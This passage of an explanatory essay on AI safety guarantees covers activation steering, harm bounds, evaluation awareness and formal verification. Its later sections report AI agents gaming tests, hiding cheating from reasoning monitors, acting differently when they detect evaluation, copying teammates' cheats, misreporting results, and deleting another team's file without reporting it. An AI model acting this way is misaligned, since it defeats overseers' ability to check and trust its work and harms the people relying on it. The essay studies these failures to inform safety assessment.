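| Model | Harmful, familiar attacks | Harmful, tailored attacks | Harmless prompts refused | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
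|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

BarrierSteer's results on familiar attacks are very good. SaP, an earlier method that uses linear barriers, left between 5 and 24 per cent of responses harmful. Tailored attacks better test whether the barriers have captured harm in general, and results on these range from excellent on Llama2 to poor on Gemma, where the failure rate also varied widely between runs. The classifier that labelled the training data also scored the test responses, so any errors in its labels would tend to favour BarrierSteer.

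Capability hardly changed, except that Qwen2's mathematics score fell by almost half. The barriers may not have caused this, because the score was equally low with a tenth of the steering strength, and three other methods that edit activations lowered it to between 12 and 13 per cent.

The choice of strength, α, matters a great deal elsewhere. Tran and colleagues state that they used α = 0.01 for these results, but the rows for Gemma, Ministral and Llama2 match their more detailed figures for α = 0.1. At 0.01, 61 per cent of Ministral's responses to tailored attacks were harmful, compared with 20 per cent at 0.1. But at 0.1, Qwen2 refused 60 per cent of harmless prompts. A developer would evidently have to tune α for each model.

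On Qwen2-1.5B, BarrierSteer's correction took 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 34 when the program solved for the barriers separately and 191 for SaP. BarrierSteer doesn't need a second language model to read the text.

Merging also works for barriers that Tran and colleagues trained separately, one for each of 14 categories of harm, such as fraud and violence. They tested the barriers on Qwen2 with new prompts from all 14 categories. Without a barrier, 22.8 per cent of responses were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7 per cent on average, and merging all 14 reduced it to 0.9 per cent. Since a barrier for one category prevented most harm in the others, each probably detects something like general harmfulness. A developer who wanted to be strict about violence but relaxed about copyright might find that hard to achieve with these barriers.

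### Keeping a distance from the boundary

A barrier function allows the system to come arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a small error is enough to cross it. Singh and colleagues address this in a paper from October 2026. They keep Silvestre and colleagues' model of the transformer and the steered first token, but replace the barrier condition with one based on a barrier Lyapunov function. This is a penalty that grows without limit as the system approaches a chosen margin ε inside the boundary. One of their versions is

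V(h) = ln( h / (h − ε) ).

The designer also picks a target clearance h_c, larger than ε. Below the target, the filter requires h to rise at a rate of at least

β (V(h) − V(h_c)) / |V′(h)|,

where β sets how quickly the clearance recovers and V′ is the slope of V. In the simulations the toxicity threshold is 0.5, ε is 0.1, h_c is 0.3 and β is 2. At h = 0.2 the clearance must then grow by at least 0.115 per unit of time, while an ordinary barrier with α = 1 would let it shrink by 0.2.

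Singh and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

h(t) ≥ min( h(0), h_c ).

A run that starts with a clearance of 0.2 never falls below 0.2, and one that starts at 0.4 may fall to 0.3 but no further.

Singh and colleagues simulated a transformer with two tokens, each moving on a circle, and compared the new filter with an ordinary barrier in 150 trials. The median closest approach to the boundary was 0.34 with the filter and 0.08 with the ordinary barrier. No trial crossed the boundary with either method, but 1.3 per cent of trials with the filter came closer than the 0.1 margin the theorem guarantees. The theorem assumes continuous control, and Singh and colleagues suspect that the simulation's finite time steps caused these violations. The filter also used far more control effort, averaging 24.2 compared with 0.43 for the ordinary barrier.

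When a disturbance of up to 0.10 was added to the control, 18 per cent of trials with the new filter crossed the boundary, compared with 55 per cent of trials with the ordinary one. At 0.20, the figures were 65 and 78 per cent.

The comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of keeping the ordinary barrier and lowering the toxicity threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. The condition would then be ḣ ≥ −α(h − 0.3), which stops the clearance from falling below 0.3 and makes a smaller clearance grow. In the idealised model, this gives the same lower bound on h. The experiment shows that a margin helps, but not that a barrier Lyapunov function is the best way to get one.

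### From the idealised model to a deployed one

Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees concern their model and its toxicity score, "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM". The proof relies on these idealisations:

- **Layers form a continuous path.** A real transformer has a few dozen separate layers, so its vectors jump. Between corrections they can overshoot, as the robot did when it held its speed for too long.
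- **Vectors stay exactly on an ellipsoid.** Real networks normalise their vectors in other ways and round their numbers.
- **Attention is simplified.** In a deployed model each token can read only earlier tokens, a restriction that Singh and colleagues do not model.
- **Nothing is left to chance.** Deployed models usually draw the next token at random. The proof covers the vector behind the prediction, but an unlikely token can still be toxic when the most likely one is harmless.
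- **The control has unlimited strength.** Where the score is nearly flat or the first token has little influence, the required correction grows without bound. If the control has a maximum strength, there may be no permitted action.
- **The score is smooth.** Many classifiers are not, so the filter would have to use a smooth copy. If the copy is accurate to within 0.03 everywhere, a margin of 0.10 on the copy leaves 0.07 on the original.
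- **The run starts well and stays in a certified region.** The clearance must exceed ε at the start and must not be shrinking too fast. Someone must also have checked that the first token has influence throughout the region the vectors pass through. The guarantee ends if they leave it.
- **Disturbances enter only through the control.** The proof allows for errors in steering the first token but not for errors in the model of the transformer itself.

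Further work could remove some of these limitations. Singh and colleagues plan to study discrete time steps, limits on the control and larger pretrained models. BarrierSteer already runs on real models, but its theorem covers only a single small step and assumes that the change in activations can be estimated from the last two tokens.

### An exact guarantee about an inexact score

Even without any of these idealisations, the proof would still be about the classifier's score and would not guarantee that the text is harmless. Suppose a filter works perfectly, releasing only text that a classifier passes, and the classifier passes 95 per cent of harmless texts and 2 per cent of harmful ones. Suppose also that the model has 10,000 possible continuations of an ordinary prompt, of which 1,000 are harmful. The filter passes 8,550 harmless continuations and 20 harmful ones. If all continuations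 are equally likely, about one released text in 430 is harmful.

If the prompt comes from someone who wants harmful text, 9,900 of the 10,000 continuations might be harmful. The filter would then pass 95 of the 100 harmless ones and 198 of the harmful ones, so about two in three released texts would be harmful. The guarantee that every released text has a passing score holds exactly in both cases. But the barrier function doesn't control the classifier's errors or what the model would otherwise have written, and the amount of harm prevented depends on both.

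A wider margin can catch harmful texts whose scores fall just on the safe side of the boundary, but not those that the classifier scores as clearly harmless. Steering, like training and search, can also make the second kind of error more common.

*Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026), which applies barrier functions to image generators, accepts this limit, concluding that no formal guarantee about the intended meaning of safety is achievable when the barrier itself is unreliable. It also reports that, in preliminary tests with the image generator Stable Diffusion, a constraint that held exactly in the network's compressed internal representation did not hold exactly in the finished image. Activations and text may differ in the same way in BarrierSteer, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees apply to activations and not to the text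 the model writes.

One response is to learn the barrier from consequences instead of judgements about text. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) trains a guardrail for language-model agents on the outcomes of their actions, such as collisions with obstacles. The guardrail predicts whether an agent's current output will lead to harm later, and replaces an unsafe action with a safer one instead of just refusing. Its predictions can still be wrong, but they are based on the harm itself rather than on someone's opinion of a sentence. This approach requires developers to observe and record outcomes, which is much harder when the harm depends on what a reader does with a reply.

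## What the guarantees leave open when agents act in unrestricted settings

Singh and colleagues limit their guarantee to an idealised transformer and its toxicity score. Each of the other guarantees assumes a fixed measure of harm and either a model of the environment or a fixed mix of situations. All of these assumptions are harder to satisfy for a general-purpose agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps, running code, browsing, editing files and sending messages for a user. Nobody can list in advance the situations it will encounter. A developer can still test the agent and certify its average score with high confidence. A short calculation shows how much harm in real use is compatible with that certificate.

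### From a certified score to harm in use

Let h be the actual harm an agent does in a given situation and m the harm that a cost model or other judge measures there, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If h is 1 for a harmful outcome and 0 for a harmless one, its average is the share of tasks that end in harm. Write P for the mix of situations in the test and Q for the mix in use. Then

E_Q[h] = E_P[m] + (E_P[h] − E_P[m]) + (E_Q[h] − E_P[h]),

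because the extra terms cancel.

The first term is the measured score, which a high-confidence test keeps below some number s. The second is the error of the measure, and it is at most ε if the measure understates average harm on the tested situations by no more than ε. The third comes from distribution shift, the difference between the tested situations and the real ones. It is at most the total variation distance,

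TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where x runs over the possible situations. This distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one mix into the other. Since h never exceeds 1, moving a tenth of the probability can add at most 0.1 to the average. Therefore

real harm in use ≤ s + ε + TV(P, Q).

If the certified score is 1 per cent, the measurement error 2 per cent and the distance 10 per cent, the bound is their sum, 13 per cent, of which the statistical test accounts for 1 percentage point.

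The bound is pessimistic, but not absurdly so. Suppose a tenth of real tasks are of a kind the test left out, and the rest match the test. If the agent does harm in 3 per cent of the familiar tasks and in all of the new ones, the total is 0.9 × 3 + 10 = 12.7 per cent. If it does no worse in the new tasks, the total stays at 3 per cent. Most agents probably fall between the two, but the test contains no information about where. A developer who can keep the rate of harm in unfamiliar tasks below 20 per cent, for instance by having a person take them over, needs to allow only 0.2 × 10 = 2 points for the shift, which lowers the bound to 5 per cent.

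The hardest part is estimating the distance. A developer can train a classifier to tell logged real tasks from test tasks. The best possible accuracy on an even mixture is ½ + TV/2, so if a classifier is right 55 per cent of the time, the distance is at least 10 per cent. But the bound needs an upper limit on the distance, and this is only a lower limit, because a better classifier might show that the distance is larger. The result also depends on how tasks are described. If x records every word of a prompt, nearly every real task is new and the distance is close to 1. The developer therefore has to use coarser features, and the calculation then misses any harm that depends on a feature left out.

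Long tasks make this worse. If the distribution for each of 100 independent steps shifts by 1 per cent, the distribution over whole tasks can shift by as much as 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The CPO bound grew so large for much the same reason.

### How optimisation enlarges the measurement error

A cost model's error depends on how the responses it scores are chosen. Suppose 1 per cent of a language model's responses are harmful but score better than any harmless response. On responses picked at random, this mistake adds one percentage point to ε. But if a program generates 128 responses and returns the one with the best score, it returns a misjudged response whenever the batch contains one, which happens 1 − 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 72 per cent of the time. The cost model is the same in both cases, and the scores look excellent. If it misjudged only one response in 10,000, the figure would be 1.3 per cent,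 so the danger depends on both the cost model's accuracy and how strongly responses are selected by score.

Training has the same effect through many small changes. If it makes no response more than k times as likely as before, the average error can grow at most k-fold. Best-of-128 selection can make a response nearly 128 times as likely. The KL penalty in RLHF keeps the average logarithm of the ratio of new to original probability small, but it does not limit k.

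Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of human judges, so that they knew the "true" score, and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised a language model against a smaller one, the true score rose and then fell, although the smaller model's score kept improving. For best-of-n selection the true score followed

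d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are fitted constants. It peaks at d = α/(2β), and any further optimisation makes the responses worse.

For agents, the measure is often a monitor that looks for reward hacking, a form of cheating in which the agent passes a check by exploiting a flaw in it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) summarises two findings about training against such a monitor. Baker and colleagues (2025) added a monitor of the model's written reasoning to the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found concealment even when the penalty applied only to the final actions, and the concealed cheating carried over to unfamiliar tasks. In such cases, m falls while h stays the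 same. The certified score improves, but ε grows by the same amount, so the bound on real harm does not change.

People make these errors too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous writer peralice (2026) describes checking an automatic grader's verdicts on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2. At first the grader seemed to have bugs, because the model's account of its solutions made them look honest. Closer inspection showed that the model had given numbers that differed from those in its code. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, starts from the premise that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable, and plants detectable cheats in coding tasks so that a program can register them. This should make ε small for the planted cheats, but for any others the developer still needs a trusted judge and a fresh sample of the final model's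 work.

### When an agent can recognise a test

The derivation uses the same h for P and Q, so it assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a given situation whether it is being tested or used. This assumption fails if the agent can recognise a test and changes its behaviour in response. One could count the signs that reveal a test as part of the situation, but if they always reveal it, the distance between test and use is 1 and the bound no longer limits harm. The alternative is to add a fourth term to the bound for the change in behaviour on otherwise identical tasks.

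Language models often recognise that they are being tested and say so in their output, as the OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Noticing a test need not change what a model does, so the size of any change is the more relevant figure. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) finds little published on this. Anthropic's audits linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, but cheema found almost no estimate of whether the awareness made those choices better or worse.

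A small experiment by peralice gives one estimate. peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. A tester who had seen only Fable 5.2's 7 per cent would need a fourth term of 27 percentage points to cover its behaviour without the added line. The experiment took a couple of days and used one rather artificial environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

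Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they tested behaved worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it what the evaluation was for shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

The two results may be compatible, since peralice's line told the model both that this was a benchmark and what it measured. If Hsu and Arnesen's pattern held generally, test scores would overstate the risk and a certificate would be conservative. But they found the largest gaps in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. If a model guesses the purpose correctly, its test scores could stop overstating the risk, or even understate it.

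### What a low cheating rate amounts to

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety benchmarks that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The test covers 20 models, and Faisal (2026) reports the score for Gemini 3.8 Flash in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

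| Model | Runs with cheating | Expected in 1,000 similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 186 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628 |

The rates vary widely between models, and the choice of model clearly matters more than most of the refinements to training algorithms that researchers debate. Even the lowest rate of cheating, 0.8 per cent, is high for an agent that works all day. At that rate, a user should expect about eight incidents in 1,000 independent tasks, and the chance of none is 0.992¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 3,000. For a 95 per cent chance of no incident in 1,000 tasks, the rate would have to fall to about one in 19,500. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is that low, a tester would need around 58,000 runs in a row without cheating.

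Gray Swan's test is far smaller. Faisal reports that it repeats each variant of a scenario five times, which implies at least 125 runs per model. With exactly 125 runs, 0.8 per cent would be a single cheat, and the true rate could still plausibly be nearly 4 per cent. The published scores suggest more runs than that, though probably not tens of thousands.

Cheating also breaks a norm rather than directly causing harm, so the table does not give values of h. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. How bad that is depends on whether the other team had a copy.

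Other tests give different rates because they vary in how they define cheating and how they elicit it. In cybersecurity tasks, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted as cheating any shortcut to the goal that fell outside the task's scope or broke its explicit rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 9.1 per cent for Claude 4.7 Opus, based on 475 runs per model. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* notes that cheating can also distort a test's results, because a model that exploits a flaw may appear to have an ability it lacks.

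Evidence from real use is plentiful but hard to turn into a failure rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users whose agents misbehaved. An AI classifier labelled 622 as destructive actions and rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the tasks that went well. The reports are more useful for the third term of the bound, since a developer could search them for kinds of task that the tests left out.

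### Cheating that spreads between agents

The expected number of incidents stays at eight per 1,000 tasks even if the tasks are not independent, as long as each still has a 0.8 per cent chance of going wrong. But the incidents may then come in clusters, with 80 in one batch of 1,000 tasks and none in the next nine. Agents that work together may also cheat more often than agents that work alone, which would raise the expected number.

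Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. It could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or write code that passed only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent of agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

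At these rates a very small risk can grow quickly. Suppose each of 16 agents has a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating in the first round. In 12 per cent of teams, at least one agent cheats. If the faulty check accepts the cheat and 94 per cent of the team then copy it, about 11 per cent of all agents cheat in the second round. (The calculation combines figures from different models, so it shows the mechanism and is not a forecast for any of them.)

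When an AI reviewer read the code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled "rejected". Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, and any cheat, accepted or not, shows them a method that works. The labels' effect on cheating supports the first explanation, and the copying of rejected cheats supports the second.

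Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number was 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. But once the cheat had been accepted into the record, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted agent that cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the habit did not always last. In a separate experiment within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those who started with an empty record.

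These results are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in Hu and colleagues (2026), an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

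The most awkward finding for the bound concerns a single sentence that Vaid had included in the instructions for teams. It told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When Vaid removed this sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, also with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 7 per cent of lone agents in the first experiment. The sentence is true of many real workplaces, but a developer comparing test tasks with real ones might easily treat it as irrelevant. A certificate based on tests without it could have been off by nearly 40 percentage points.

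### A release decision and a release test

In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. The outcome resembles HC-RLHF's "No Solution Found". It shows that a company will sometimes hold back a commercially valuable model on safety grounds.

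A formal release test would have required OpenAI to specify in advance a measured quantity, a limit, a sample size, a tolerated probability of passing a bad model, and a rule for trying again after a failure. An outsider could then calculate how often the procedure would pass a bad model. A company standard that relies on judgement does not allow this calculation. But people using judgement can respond to a kind of deception that nobody thought to define in advance, which a formal test of average cost would miss.

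The rule for trying again matters here because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Its result of 0.8 per cent in Gray Swan's test is reassuring partly because Gray Swan keeps the test items private, so developers can't train on them. The test is therefore closer to a fresh sample than a company's own repeated tests, but it covers only cheating, and the result came after the release.

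Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents the case for its models as an argument. It makes numbered claims, such as that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and then lists limitations, including that the models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. Arguing this way makes it possible to weigh evidence that has no common scale, but two careful readers can disagree about what probability "very unlikely" implies.

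Tests before release cannot show what mix of situations an agent will meet afterwards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* therefore argues that control should rest mainly on staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation, though testing beforehand is still necessary. Monitoring replaces guesses about Q in the bound with observations of it, but those observations also contain errors. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

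### The case for formal control theory

Researchers disagree about whether better mathematics could shrink the two larger terms. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He says that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise or compare, and that researchers lack a common account of where in a system each safeguard acts and how safeguards affect one another. He proposes a stack of ten layers, from physical hardware through training and outputs up to society. For example, a badly designed data pipeline in the training layer could defeat a good safety filter in the output layer.

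His illustration links training to behaviour with two equations:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − uₜ + ξₜ  and  yₜ = cᵀwₜ + vₜ.

Here w is the list of the model's parameters, u is the controller's correction, y is a safety score such as toxicity, and ξ and v are random noise. The vector c, which is available to the controller, translates parameters into the score. If there is a single parameter with c = 1, and the controller removes half of the remaining distance to the target at each step, the parameter settles around the target with a standard deviation about 1.15 times that of the training noise. An engineer can therefore calculate in advance how far the score will stray, which most alignment methods don't allow.

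The difficulty is knowing c, because a real model has billions of parameters and no known, fixed list of weights relates them to toxicity. If the true c in the example were 1.5, the controller would bring the parameter exactly to its target but leave the score 50 per cent too high. Perrier presents the example as a toy and anticipates the objection that such methods are infeasible. He answers that stochastic control, the branch of control theory that deals with randomness, represents uncertainty explicitly and can target expected outcomes or high-probability bounds instead of absolute guarantees.

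That answer is only partly convincing. A high-probability bound still needs a description of the uncertainty, and a bell curve does not describe disturbances like the sentence in Vaid's experiment. But control theory can be useful without a complete proof. PID multipliers reduced violations in simulated robots, although no theorem covers their neural policies, and with Perrier's stack a developer would at least have to state which assumptions are made at each layer.

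### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a more ambitious programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their AI system would have three components: a world model that describes how its actions affect the world, a safety specification that states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. They argue that tests alone cannot provide high assurance, because a system can pass a test and still fail later.

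A proof can make the first term of the three-term bound tiny, so the dispute is about the other two. Here the measurement error is the harm that the specification omits, and the distribution shift is the difference between the world model and the world. If the proof limits specified harm to 0.01 per cent and the other terms stay at 2 and 10 per cent, the bound falls from 13 to 12.01 per cent. The programme is worthwhile only if people can write world models and specifications good enough to make those two terms much smaller.

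Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that models of the physical world are too coarse, and data about its present state too incomplete, to support strong guarantees about the threats people most worry about. In his view, a proof would at best cover a rough approximation of the world for a short time. The properties to be proved are also hard to specify. A collision is easy to define, but manipulation, unfair treatment and betrayal of trust have no accepted mathematical definitions. Even three simple rules can go wrong in many ways, as the puzzle of the white fence shows.

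Supporters reasonably reply that a world model can be cautious without being accurate. A car's controller doesn't need to predict what the driver ahead will do if it allows for the hardest braking physically possible. If the model includes everything the world might do, the distance term disappears. But an agent using such a model may not act at all, like the delivery robot that could avoid every collision only by staying off the bridge.

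Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) develop a probabilistic version in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Before each action, their proposed guardrail searches many hypotheses about the world for one that is plausible and predicts a high risk of harm. Suppose an action is harmless under a hypothesis with 90 per cent probability, has a 10 per cent chance of doing harm under one with 9 per cent, and is certain to do harm under one with 1 per cent. The average risk is 1.9 per cent, but a guardrail that considers every hypothesis with at least 1 per cent probability would use the highest risk among them, 100 per cent, and block the action. This protects people if the true hypothesis is on the list and has enough probability. Dickson's objection then applies to the list, because someone still has to supply hypotheses that include what will actually happen.

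The verifier has improved fastest since 2024, because AI systems have become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check. This weakens the old complaint that formal proofs take too much labour, but it does little for the other two components. A proof assistant can confirm that a proof establishes an exactly stated theorem about numbers, but no program can confirm that a definition of harm includes everything people would object to.

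Both sides are partly right about the agent that deleted another team's file. A general specification would have to define "still in use" and model what every team is doing. This is roughly the kind of specification Dickson thinks nobody can write. A narrower one would state that the agent never deletes a file it did not create. The operating system can enforce this rule, and engineers can in principle prove that it does, because they only have to model software with known rules. The proof would hold for every prompt and every model, including models that can tell when they are being tested. However, the rule would not stop the agent from telling the other team that the file is obsolete and asking them to delete it.
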